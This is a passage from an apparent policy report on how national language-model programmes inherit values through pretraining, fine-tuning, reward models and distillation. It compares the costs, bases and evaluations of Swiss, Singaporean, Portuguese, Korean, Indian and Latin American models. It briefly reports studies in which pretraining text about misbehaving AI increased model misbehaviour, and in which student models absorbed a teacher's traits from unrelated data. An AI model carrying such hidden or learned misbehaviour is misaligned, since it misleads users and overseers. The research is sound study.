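The fine-tuning data was less political than the pretraining data but more one-sided. About 5.4% of pretraining documents took a political side, and 1.7 to 2.6 times as many leaned left as right. In OLMo's fine-tuning data, 2.6% took a side, and 6.3 times as many leaned left as right. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found only a slight political lean in models before instruction training. Pretraining may set the direction of the lean and fine-tuning may strengthen it. But pretrained models answer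 so erratically that a strong lean could look like a slight one.

Experiments that change the training text give better evidence of cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems, and reports that models given more documents about misbehaving AI misbehaved notably more. This shows that descriptions in pretraining text can alter a model's conduct, but the text described AI, so the result may not extend to a country's views on subjects such as marriage.

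An experiment on Chinese state media bears more directly on national values. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

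Such text is already in the data that developers use. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million matching documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from all 136 countries in pretraining corpora. An audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, described in the political science publication Good Authority, compared the model's answers in the national language with its answers in English. The less free a country's media, the more the national-language answers favoured those in power. The audit can't prove that state media caused the difference, but the Llama experiment makes that explanation plausible.

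Where a government controls the press, a corpus of national text over-represents what that government allowed people to print. A model trained on it may misrepresent the population's values even though the text is local.

Pretraining also gives a model moral judgements that ordinary questions fail to bring out. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) gave four pretrained models statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". An algorithm labelled the statements true or false without using human judgements. It searched for the set of labels that had the fewest contradictions and in which the model could best predict each label from the others. On one collection of everyday moral claims, these labels matched people's verdicts at least 81% of the time. The smallest Llama model had done little better than chance when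 asked directly.

The method worked especially well on commonsense morality in a test called ETHICS, where it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96%. Annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the test's short scenarios. So a developer who adapts Mistral-7B starts with a model that already contains the moral common sense of English-speaking countries in usable form. It may also contain Jordanian common sense, which these tests don't measure.

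### What an adapted model keeps

Many national models start from the weights of a foreign model. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) argues that such a model inherits its cultural outlook from its base model, along with its knowledge and licence, and that fine-tuning changes little except style and format. Câmara founded a company that develops its own models, and he supports the claim with earlier research and does not test it himself. The WildChat result contradicts the strongest version of his argument, because fine-tuning on a quarter of a million examples considerably changed the stances of Llama models.

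Christian and colleagues provide better evidence for a weaker version of the claim. They studied reward models, which many developers use in preference optimization to predict how people would rate an answer. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model on human rankings. In earlier research, they had compared how two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same rankings, scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The top-scoring answer was "Love" for the model based on Google's Gemma and "Freedom" for the one based on Meta's Llama.

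The new study found the same pattern across ten leading reward models. Those based on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. The difference also appeared in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, before any instruction training. Both are American, so even choosing between American base models is partly a choice between values.

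They then trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data. The gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 ranked pairs. In a further test with reward models based on Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000 pairs. Another team's models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team had used a technique designed to preserve much of the original model.

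A foreign base model can therefore influence the outcome of the formula above in two ways. It supplies the old probabilities, and if the developer also builds the reward model from it, it affects the rewards too. Even if local raters rank every pair, the reward model trained on their rankings may still have leanings from the foreign base.

Christian and colleagues' result is a reason to expect some inheritance from the base model, but it doesn't show how much of Llama's values will remain in a ministry's chatbot. The study used one-word answers, which are far from real advice. It also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which may have preserved more of the base. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction training and found no common direction of change. Llama and Qwen became more likely to let personal preferences override cultural norms,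 while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norms.

Political restrictions in Chinese models are easier to observe than other inherited traits, because a refusal is more obvious than a lean in a model's answers. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of those critical of China. The restriction could be in the weights, in which case anyone who adapts the model inherits it, or in a filter that the company runs around the model, which would not be included in a download.

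The evidence on R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, is mixed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's refusals persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its answers, which suggests that they came from training. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China with those of a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed from the group's, but those of a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not.

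Not every Chinese model behaves this way. *R1dacted* (2025) gave 10,030 sensitive prompts to Alibaba's QwQ-32B and counted only 13 clear refusals. But *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that a model's region of origin influences its answers. The region affects the choice of training text, the languages the model supports and the moderation rules, and outsiders can hardly separate these influences. Before adapting a foreign model, a government should use its own questions to test the exact copy it plans to use.

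### Learning from another model's answers

A country can also import values without using foreign weights. Writing hundreds of thousands of good example answers is slow and expensive, so developers often have a stronger model write them. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a common way to pass on skills such as mathematics and programming.

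A model trained on another model's conversations can pick up its stances along with its skills. WildChat's neutral answers on immigration came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. By training Llama on them, Bhatia and colleagues in effect gave Meta's model OpenAI's idea of tact. If a developer in Hanoi translated the same conversations into Vietnamese, the translated answers would avoid taking a position much as the originals do.

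Developers who train on AI-written text could pass on values without noticing, even if they read through the examples and remove the political ones. *Imprinting* (2026) made teacher models with different attitudes to harmful requests, then trained student models on their correct solutions to science and mathematics questions. The questions were the same for every student and included no harmful requests, and the solutions included no refusals. The study found that this kind of training can still shift a student's behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) draws a similar warning from an earlier study by Cloud and colleagues, in which models picked up traits from data that had no apparent connection with them.

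When Google DeepMind filtered the fine-tuning data for its own products to remove examples of an unwanted trait, the trait often remained. Its interpretability team has listed seven possible explanations. If the makers of Gemini find filtering hard with full access to the data, a small national laboratory that buys examples generated by a foreign model will find it harder.

The safest alternative is to have local people write the answers. Their answers will cost more than a frontier model's and may be clumsier, so a developer has to decide which subjects justify the expense. Who writes the answer matters a good deal for advice on inheritance disputes and probably little for explanations of long division, although *Imprinting* gives some reason to think it could matter there too.

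### How much national text is enough?

Suppose a country collects one billion tokens of its own text, and a developer adds them to a corpus of 15 trillion. Their share is

10⁹ / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.007%

or one token in 15,000. The national text has the same small weight in the average error that pretraining minimizes.

A billion tokens hold less content in some languages than in others. Câmara counted the tokens in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that the Amharic version had 6.8 times as many as the English, even with the newest commercial tokenizer he tested. At that rate, a billion tokens of Amharic hold about as much content as 150 million tokens of English.

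The developer can increase the share by oversampling, which means showing the model the same text several times. If *n* is the size of the national text, *N* the size of the whole corpus and *k* the number of passes through the national text, its share becomes

*kn* / (*N* + (*k* − 1)*n*)

Ten passes raise the text's share of the training data to 0.07%, and 100 passes raise it to 0.66%. Reaching 1% takes about 150 passes. The model has then seen every sentence 150 times and may have memorized many of them, but the repetition has added no new opinions or experiences. Oversampling helps most when a country has a fair amount of text to begin with.

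Adding national text late in pretraining gives it a larger share of the mixture without requiring more of it. Developers often finish pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses a much smaller set of selected text. OLMo 3's main mixture has about 6 trillion tokens, and its midtraining mixture has 100 billion. A billion tokens of national text would make up 0.017% of the first but 1% of the second, without any repetition. A country that continues pretraining someone else's open-weights model can choose the whole mixture for that stage. Waight and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 6,400 documents. Even at a thousand tokens each, those documents would total only 6.4 million tokens.

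Text added late in training may not change every aspect of a model's values, though. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added documents about an assistant with specified values to the pretraining of models with up to 3 billion parameters. According to a summary by MATS, a research fellowship programme, adding the documents from the beginning worked better than adding them only at the end, and the late addition did not change how the models prioritized values. The advantage of starting early also grew with the amount of pretraining.

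This could be consistent with the state-media experiment. Waight and colleagues measured attitudes to particular leaders and institutions, which may be easier to change than how a model ranks honesty, loyalty and freedom. If so, training on national text at a late stage would change how a model describes the country's politics more than it would change its advice on a family quarrel. None of these studies compared the two effects in the same model.

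A source's share of the documents on a topic can also matter more than its share of the whole corpus. State-coordinated media made up only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, but up to 24% of those that named political leaders or institutions. The second figure is more relevant when someone asks about a leader. Similarly, a billion tokens of Lao text could contain most of what anyone has written in Lao about marriage. That text would strongly influence a model's answer to a question about marriage asked in Lao, but would have much less influence if the same person asked in English.

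### Who can intervene at each stage

The same arithmetic applies to withholding text. Removing a billion tokens from 15 trillion hardly affects a model in general, but if a community wrote half of the available text about its own wedding customs and withholds it, outsiders will have written all the text that remains. Withholding can protect knowledge that the community doesn't want to share, but it is unlikely to correct a bad description.

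A behaviour charter, a written statement of how a model should behave, has no effect on its own. The Swiss AI Charter, for example, can influence a model only if developers use it to write training text, judge answers or instruct the finished model. Even if its wording comes from a public process, engineers may still decide how much weight it gets in training.

The table lists the main ways to influence a model's values. In most of them, a developer decides how to use the text or judgements that other people provide.

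| Intervention | Stage it acts on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding text | Mainly pretraining | Rights holders and communities, as long as developers respect their refusal |
| Supplying text | Pretraining, including midtraining | Publishers, archives and communities supply it, and the developer sets its share |
| Writing example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | The developer and its hired writers, or the maker of the model that generates the answers |
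| Ranking answers | Preference optimization | Raters choose, but the developer selects the raters, the guidelines and the pairs |
| Writing a charter | Usually fine-tuning and preference optimization | The developer, sometimes with a government or a public consultation |
| Setting instructions at use | After training | The chatbot's operator and, within its limits, the user |

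## How do governments build national models?

A government that wants its own language model can train one from scratch, which takes trillions of tokens of text, or adapt a model with open weights. Training from scratch lets a country choose everything that goes into the model. Adapting is so much cheaper that Singapore, Portugal and Chile have all chosen it.

### Cost, control and dependence

Developers measure training in GPU hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, which collects these figures from technical reports, lists about 6 million GPU hours for the larger version of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that Swiss universities trained from scratch. Version 3 of Singapore's SEA-LION is the same size, but its developers started from Meta's Llama and used about 76,000 GPU hours.

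The same list gives dollar costs for DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1, and both come to $2 per GPU hour. The table below applies that price to four national models, though the real price depends on the chip and on whether the state already owns it. The hours for Portugal's model, Amália, come from the chip counts and running times in *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026), and the hours for the newest SEA-LION come from *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026).

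| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Tokens of pretraining paid for | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | None | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6,000,000 | $12 million |
| SEA-LION v3 | Llama | 70 billion | 200 billion | 76,000 | $150,000 |
| Amália | EuroLLM | 9 billion | 107 billion | 26,000 | $52,000 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3 | 120 billion | 33.5 billion | 8,700 | $17,000 |

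The adapted models look cheap partly because Meta, Nvidia and others had already paid to train the models they are built on. The figures also cover only the final training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that a project's total computing, including experiments, comes to 1.2 to 4 times as much. Staff can cost more than chips. *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"* (Amado, 2026) reports that Portugal spent €5.5 million on Amália and that 60 researchers worked on it over 18 months. If they all worked full time, the entire budget would come to about €5,100 per researcher per month, with nothing left for computing.

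Training a model from scratch also requires people who have done it before, and there are few of them. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, which several developers of Apertus and SEA-LION helped write, warns that losing one lead engineer can delay a project by months or even years. It advises governments short of money or expertise to adapt an existing open model.

A ministry that adapts a model gains real control because it can keep running the weights it has downloaded, whatever their maker does next. This gives it some protection against a cut-off like the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But it can't redo the pretraining, and some early decisions are hard to reverse. The developers of SEA-LION v4.8 kept Nvidia's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous tokenizer did. The developers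 concluded that more training text could not fully make up for this. Replacing the tokenizer would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained.

Adapting also depends on a continuing supply of good open models. When Singapore began its programme, the first Llama's licence forbade commercial use, so AI Singapore pretrained two small models of its own, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. By the time of version 2, others had released models under looser licences, and frontier developers were training on far more text than a government team could legally gather, so Singapore switched to adapting.

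The supply of open models could shrink again. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, warned in July 2026 that the United States had moved from promoting open models towards closed ones and that China might follow, as Lee (2026) reported in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. A country would keep the weights it already had, but they would gradually fall behind newer models.

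Both routes still depend on foreign hardware. The Swiss, Singaporean and Portuguese teams all trained on Nvidia chips, and South Korea's government supplies its contestants with them.

### Six programmes

The next table compares six programmes as they stood in late 2026. Tokens marked "added" are those a programme used in addition to its base model's original pretraining.

| Programme | Builder | Support | Parameters | Training text | Starting point |
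|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre | Time on a public supercomputer | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens, about 40% non-English | None |
| Singapore: SEA-LION and MERaLiON | AI Singapore and the research agency A*STAR | S$70 million | 30 and 120 billion (SEA-LION v4.8) | 150 and 33.5 billion tokens added | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (SEA-LION v4.8) |
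| India: Chariot-1 | Chariot Artificial Intelligence | IndiaAI Mission, amount not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| South Korea: national competition | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs in the second half of 2026 | 688 billion (SK Telecom) | Not stated | The teams' own models |
| Portugal: Amália | Universities and research centres | €7 million up to 2027 | 9 billion | 107 billion tokens added | EuroLLM |
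| Latin America: Latam-GPT | Chile's CENIA with about 60 institutions | US$250,000 in Microsoft cloud credits, among other support | 70 billion | 300 billion tokens added | Llama 3.1 |

**Switzerland**'s project began with a new supercomputer, Alps, which has some 11,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers wanted to find out whether a public system could train a large language model, and to show that developers could respect data owners' rights. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* describes the result from the point of view of Schlag, one of the project's leaders. The first version, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, came out in September 2025.

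About 60% of that text was English because the mix followed the web's proportions, so Swiss text can't have made up much of it. If Apertus is to express Swiss values, they will have to come mainly from later training, and Schlag lists alignment to Swiss values as one step in the project's release cycle. Other open-weights models currently evaluate Apertus's answers against the Swiss AI Charter. Version 1.5, released in 2026, continues from the first version and also handles images and sound. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Schlag as saying the project is not about competing with private companies' frontier models.

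**India** launched Chariot-1 on 26 November 2026. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams that the government's IndiaAI Mission chose to build sovereign models, pretrained it from scratch. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the ministry wants models that meet India's "unique technological, linguistic and societal requirements". The work the article describes is mostly linguistic. Chariot's engineers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, which cuts the number of tokens in Indian text by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's tokenizer. SEA-LION's developers could not easily have done the same, because they were working with another developer's model. The suite also includes a speech generator for English and ten Indian languages. Earlier Indian models include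 Airavata, a Hindi model from the research group AI4Bharat, and Sarvam-1, which Sarvam AI built for the country's major languages.

**South Korea** runs a knockout competition. In 2025, the government chose five teams to build models that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones. It dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, added the start-up Motif Technologies, and dropped Motif in August. Lee (2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*) reports that the responsible ministry has not decided whether to continue the project beyond its third stage. The ministry plans to pick two winners in early 2027, according to 박 (2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

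**Singapore** began its programme in 2023. Its models include SEA-LION, which covers Southeast Asian languages, and MERaLiON, which specializes in speech. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, described SEA-LION as a base model grounded in regional context and acknowledged that it is not a frontier model.

Portugal released Amália, its national language model, on 1 July 2026. The prime minister, Luís Montenegro, said it would give the country more autonomy and sovereignty and less dependence. The researchers aimed more narrowly to serve European Portuguese, since most Portuguese text online is Brazilian. They took 195 terabytes of pages from the national web archive, removed Brazilian domains and poor-quality text, and kept 5.8 billion tokens.

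**Latam-GPT** has the most explicit cultural purpose of the six. *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026) reports that the developers want to counter linguistic bias and cultural limitations in existing models. Its promoters say that Spanish makes up about 4% of large models' training data and Portuguese about 2%. The model runs on Microsoft's cloud, and in October 2026 CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, signed a two-year agreement with the company. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) notes that the agreement does not settle the terms on which others may use or modify the model.

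Latin America is also a market that other governments want. In 2022 Spain set aside €1 billion over five years for technology in Spanish and the country's other languages. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, writes that the Spanish government explicitly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America. Peruvians could therefore end up choosing between two models fluent in Spanish, one from California and one from Spain, the former colonial power.

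### How much of an adapted model comes from abroad?

SEA-LION's developers have changed their approach from version to version. AI Singapore trained version 1 itself. Version 2 started from an open model with 8 billion parameters, and version 3 came in variants based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For version 4, the developers used both an American and a Chinese base. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the developers trained Gemma 3 on about 500 billion further tokens in 11 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on about 100 billion in seven. Version 4.8, from September 2026, is based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. A claim that SEA-LION is "Chinese" or "American" may therefore be true of only some of the models released under that name.

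Nvidia's influence on version 4.8 goes well beyond the starting weights. After the extra pretraining, the developers used on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained generates an answer and training moves its choice at each token towards what a stronger teacher model would have chosen. The teacher was Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger Nvidia model. The developers then merged the result with one of Nvidia's finished models by combining their parameters.

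The added text was in local languages but did not always reflect a local outlook. The developers favoured questions and answers, reasoning problems, computer code and translations to and from English, rather than relying mainly on ordinary web pages. Such material is sensible for teaching skills, but it probably contains fewer opinions about family or religion than novels and newspapers do. The developers included no dedicated Filipino text at this stage. They also trained the model on example answers in Southeast Asian languages, which could shift its values more than the added text.

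Amália is built on EuroLLM-9B, a model from a project for European languages. The Portuguese team changed the last phase of that model's pretraining. The 5.8 billion tokens from the web archive made up about 5% of the text in that phase.

But the team used American and Chinese models for fine-tuning. By token count, 57% of the example data came from Nvidia's Nemotron collections. Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers for new examples in European Portuguese, because the team found it the best open model for that variety. DeepSeek's model produced safety examples in English, and Qwen wrote many of the preferred answers in mathematics for the next stage, preference optimization. The team compiled only 356 examples by hand, about 0.002% of the tokens, on Portuguese usage and on Amália itself. It also added a safety dataset designed for Portuguese culture during preference optimization.

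The experiments with WildChat and Alpaca showed that example answers can change a model's stances even when nobody chose the answers for that purpose. Portugal controls Amália's weights, but foreign models generated many of the example answers used in the training stage that shapes its advice. To replace those answers, Portugal would have to spend more on Portuguese writers than on GPU time.

Latam-GPT's developers started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it further on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English text, much of it directly from Latin American countries, according to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). That is about 2% of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta reports for Llama 3, although text used late in training can affect a model more than its share of the data suggests.

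A model trained from scratch can still depend on other models at some stage, as Apertus did when other models judged its answers. In South Korea's August round, ten outside experts scored the teams' work and checked whether each model met a minimum standard of independence.

### How governments judge success

In February 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked whether the S$70 million programme had met its objectives and which indicators the government used to measure progress. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied in writing that scientists and engineers had learned to build and adapt models, that organizations such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Indonesian company GoTo had used the models in applications, and that the teams were working with companies including Google and Microsoft. The answer referred to the region's "cultural and linguistic contexts",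 but gave no numerical target and no measure of whether the models expressed the values of people who live there.

These results are reasonable for a programme meant mainly to build expertise. Its developers also test more than the ministry's answer suggests. In one test, which native speakers helped design, they ask models how they would respond to situations in everyday Filipino life. Engineers use such tests to guide their work, but the government did not cite them to parliament as evidence that the money was well spent.

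South Korea has published a much more detailed scoring system. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the breakdown for August's round:

- 25 points for an international index of model performance
- 15 points for a test by a state agency, covering mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions
- 35 points from the ten outside experts, for strategy, results and wider benefit
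- 15 points from 49 heads of AI start-ups
- 10 points from 185 members of the public, whom the ministry selected at random within quotas for age and sex

None of these categories is about values. The public's ratings could reveal a mismatch in values if people mark down advice that seems foreign to them, but the PRISM data suggest that users mostly reward answers they find helpful. The public also had less say than the start-up executives, with a tenth of the points.

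The scoring rewards usefulness. Motif's model came tenth in the world on the international index, the highest place for any model from outside the United States and China, but the ministry eliminated it because it did worse than its rivals on usability and practical application.

Security became more urgent in mid-2026, after Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and other advanced models showed Seoul that it might lose access to tools for defending its networks. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that on 16 July Bae announced a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Developers would build it by training the existing national models on security data, and public bodies would use it first. Bae also said that a Mythos-class model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, at a hardware cost of 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion).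 Korean developers were then receiving the equivalent of 500 to 735 GPUs.

Korea's competition was about national strength from the start, so security did not displace values. But the new plans make it less likely that values will become a priority, because a model can fully succeed at finding security flaws in a power company's software regardless of how it would advise a Korean woman about her mother-in-law.

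Apertus's developers defined good performance as staying close to the best open models while respecting data owners and serving many languages. Portugal's team compared Amália with other models on school exams, grammar and the differences between European and Brazilian Portuguese. Both are better tests of a model than a list of partners, but they mostly measure knowledge and skill.

### Who uses national models?

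Apertus has the clearest usage figure. People and organizations had downloaded it 1.8 million times by the end of 2025 and more than 2.2 million times by the time version 1.5 was in training. However, downloads are a weak measure of public use, because a single download may serve a whole canton or never be opened.

The known users of Apertus are mostly institutions. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts. Both are good uses of a model that runs on the owner's machines, but neither involves a citizen asking for personal advice, such as whether to take a job in another city or stay near ageing parents.

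Amália is not meant to be a "Portuguese ChatGPT" either, according to Ledo's opinion piece *Amália* in the magazine *Sábado*. The government released it for the whole ecosystem (Caçador, 2026, *AMÁLIA fica hoje "disponível para todo o ecossistema"*), which in practice means that companies, universities and public bodies can build services on it. If they do, people may use Amália without knowing its name. Singapore relies on the Monetary Authority and GoTo in the same way, and it chose smaller models for version 4 because organizations in the region had trouble paying to run large ones.

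Neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires anyone to use its model, and foreign companies are hard to displace. *Buy versus Build an LLM* cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market for business access to language models in 2025. Because the survey covers businesses, it shows what a company is likely to choose when it builds a service for consumers, but not what consumers use at home.

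South Korea may have the best chance of reaching the public, because the companies competing to build its national model already have customers. The ministry credited SK Telecom with large commercial deployments and Upstage with building its model into Daum, a Korean internet portal. Upstage plans to expand everyday use of its model through Daum in the final stage (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). People who use Daum for news or email would not have to seek out a national model, though they could still take personal questions to ChatGPT.

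## Do national models match their own publics better?

Governments seldom check whether their models express local values, but researchers have started to. Some of the researchers' tests measure language skills or cultural knowledge instead of values, and a national model could do better than ChatGPT on one of the three and worse on the others.

### Knowing facts about the country

Chae and colleagues, who drew up the three criteria for a sovereign model, tested ten models in six languages. They collected 787 multiple-choice questions, between 100 and 227 per language, from citizenship tests, school and civil-service exams, and online quizzes. Most of the questions are about history, geography, society and customs. The questions test knowledge rather than values, since an immigrant can pass a citizenship test without sharing the country's values.

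The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six national models, next to the two American models in the comparison.

| Language | National model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Korean | Exaone 3 7.8B | 44.8 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama 8B | 61.4 | 95.0 | 62.4 |
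| French | Mistral Large 123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |

GPT-4o beat the national models in every language except Chinese, where Qwen2-72B led by four questions out of 109. Typhoon, made in Thailand, and Nordic-Llama, made in Sweden, are both adaptations of Llama 3 8B. Typhoon answered three fewer questions correctly than the original out of 227 in Thai, and Nordic-Llama one fewer out of 101 in Norwegian. These differences are too small to show that adaptation destroyed knowledge, but the test detected no added knowledge either. About a fifth of the Thai questions were on subjects such as mathematics and science. Without them, Typhoon still trailed Llama 3 8B, at 50.9% to 53.7%.

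The comparison with GPT-4o puts the smaller models at a disadvantage. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, but it was a frontier model in 2024, while Typhoon has 8 billion parameters. Among the large models, HyperClovaX beat Mistral Large and Qwen2-72B on the Korean questions by more than 14 points. Training on Korean text thus seems to have given it an advantage over every large rival except the strongest. Exaone 3.5, a later Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.2%, slightly above the 73.0% of Llama 3.3, which is more than twice its size.

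Chae and colleagues also checked whether models generally do better in their home language. The models averaged 77.3% in their home language and 65.0% in others, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time (p = 0.108). The home average probably exaggerates the advantage because it includes GPT-4o and Llama 3 in English, where even the weakest of the ten models scored 83%.

All these models date from 2024, and both national and foreign models have improved since. Apertus, released a year later, shows a similar pattern. Its developers wrote a test of knowledge about Switzerland in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. The finished 70-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%, compared with 74.3% for Llama 3.3, an American model of the same size. Among the pretrained versions with 8 billion parameters, Apertus scored 62.1% and Llama 3.1 scored 58.5%. So a country that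 trains a small model from scratch can match a foreign one on knowledge of that country, but as the models grow, it has to keep up with the foreign developer's general progress.

India offers a better test of adaptation because it has many models to compare. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six Indian models and six global ones, and compared four of the Indian models with the versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral they were adapted from. It used 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs. Aryabhatta scored 53%, compared with 50% for its base model. The other three scored lower than their base models, with Gajendra at 45% compared with 57% for its base.

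The largest loss was on etiquette. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indian model in the study, got 35% of the answers right on 29 Indian scenarios, about what you would get by guessing among three options. Its base model, Mistral 3.1, got 61%. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt using only her left hand. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, while Sarvam-M consistently called it acceptable.

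Some of these losses may reflect poorer instruction-following rather than lost knowledge. The researchers compared the Indian models with instruction-tuned versions of the base models, but several Indian developers had started from the raw pretrained versions. Airavata and Gajendra scored close to chance on American etiquette too, which suggests a general weakness.

### What native speakers thought

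Chae and colleagues had 15 native speakers, two or three per country, rate the ten models' writing from 1 to 5, because a multiple-choice score doesn't measure whether an answer sounds right to the people it is for. The raters didn't know which model had written each text. The models answered five questions in each language about topics such as greetings, taboos and food. They also continued a passage from a well-known novel, such as Pak Kyongni's *The Land* for Korean.

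The Korean raters gave GPT-4o 4.8 for cultural fit on the questions and HyperClovaX 4.3. On the novel, HyperClovaX scored higher, 4.7 to 4.3. In Chinese, Qwen2-72B had the best exam score but got 3.8 for cultural fit, below GPT-4o (4.2) and France's Mistral Large (4.0).

The Thai ratings show most clearly that language and culture can come apart:

| Ratings of the Thai answers | Llama 3 8B | Typhoon 8B | GPT-4o |
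|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Cultural fit | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Adapting Llama made its Thai much more natural, but the raters did not find its content more culturally Thai. In Norwegian, the adapted Nordic-Llama scored lower than the original Llama on both fluency (1.3) and cultural fit (1.8). HyperClovaX, a Korean model, scored 4.2 and 4.0 on the same measures.

With only two Thai and two Norwegian raters, one person's taste can move a score by a whole point. The raters also agreed only moderately on cultural fit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.37 or 0.51 for the questions and 0.22 or 0.41 for the novels, depending on the formula. A half-point difference between two models therefore means little, but the gap between Nordic-Llama and GPT-4o, which got a perfect 5.0, is too wide to dismiss.

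The questions are a bigger limitation for anyone interested in values. Chae and colleagues wrote them mostly from the viewpoint of a foreigner, such as a traveller wondering what to wear to a Korean wedding. (Both Korean models wrongly suggested traditional dress.) A good reply requires accurate knowledge of etiquette and a polite tone, but seldom a judgement about values.

### Indian models and Indian opinion

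Agarwal and colleagues tested values as well. They took 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indian and American opinion clearly differ, and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer. They then calculated how far each model leaned towards one country:

lean = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

Sim measures the similarity between two sets of answers, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical shares. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, another way of comparing how answers split across the options. Suppose a model's similarity is 0.55 to Indian opinion and 0.70 to American opinion, and the two publics have a similarity of 0.50, so the distance between them is also 0.50. The lean is then (0.55 − 0.70) / 0.50 = −0.30, or 30% of the way from neutral to the American extreme. The score falls between −1 and 1 because a model's distances to the two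 countries can't differ by more than the distance between the countries.

No model leaned significantly towards India when asked in English. Sarvam-M leaned 22% towards the United States, further than the Mistral model it was adapted from. Some other Indian models scored close to zero, but this doesn't mean that they resembled Indian opinion. A model equally far from Indian and American opinion scores zero, and one that answers almost at random might too. When asked in Hindi, two Indian models had a significant lean towards India, of only 7% and 4%.

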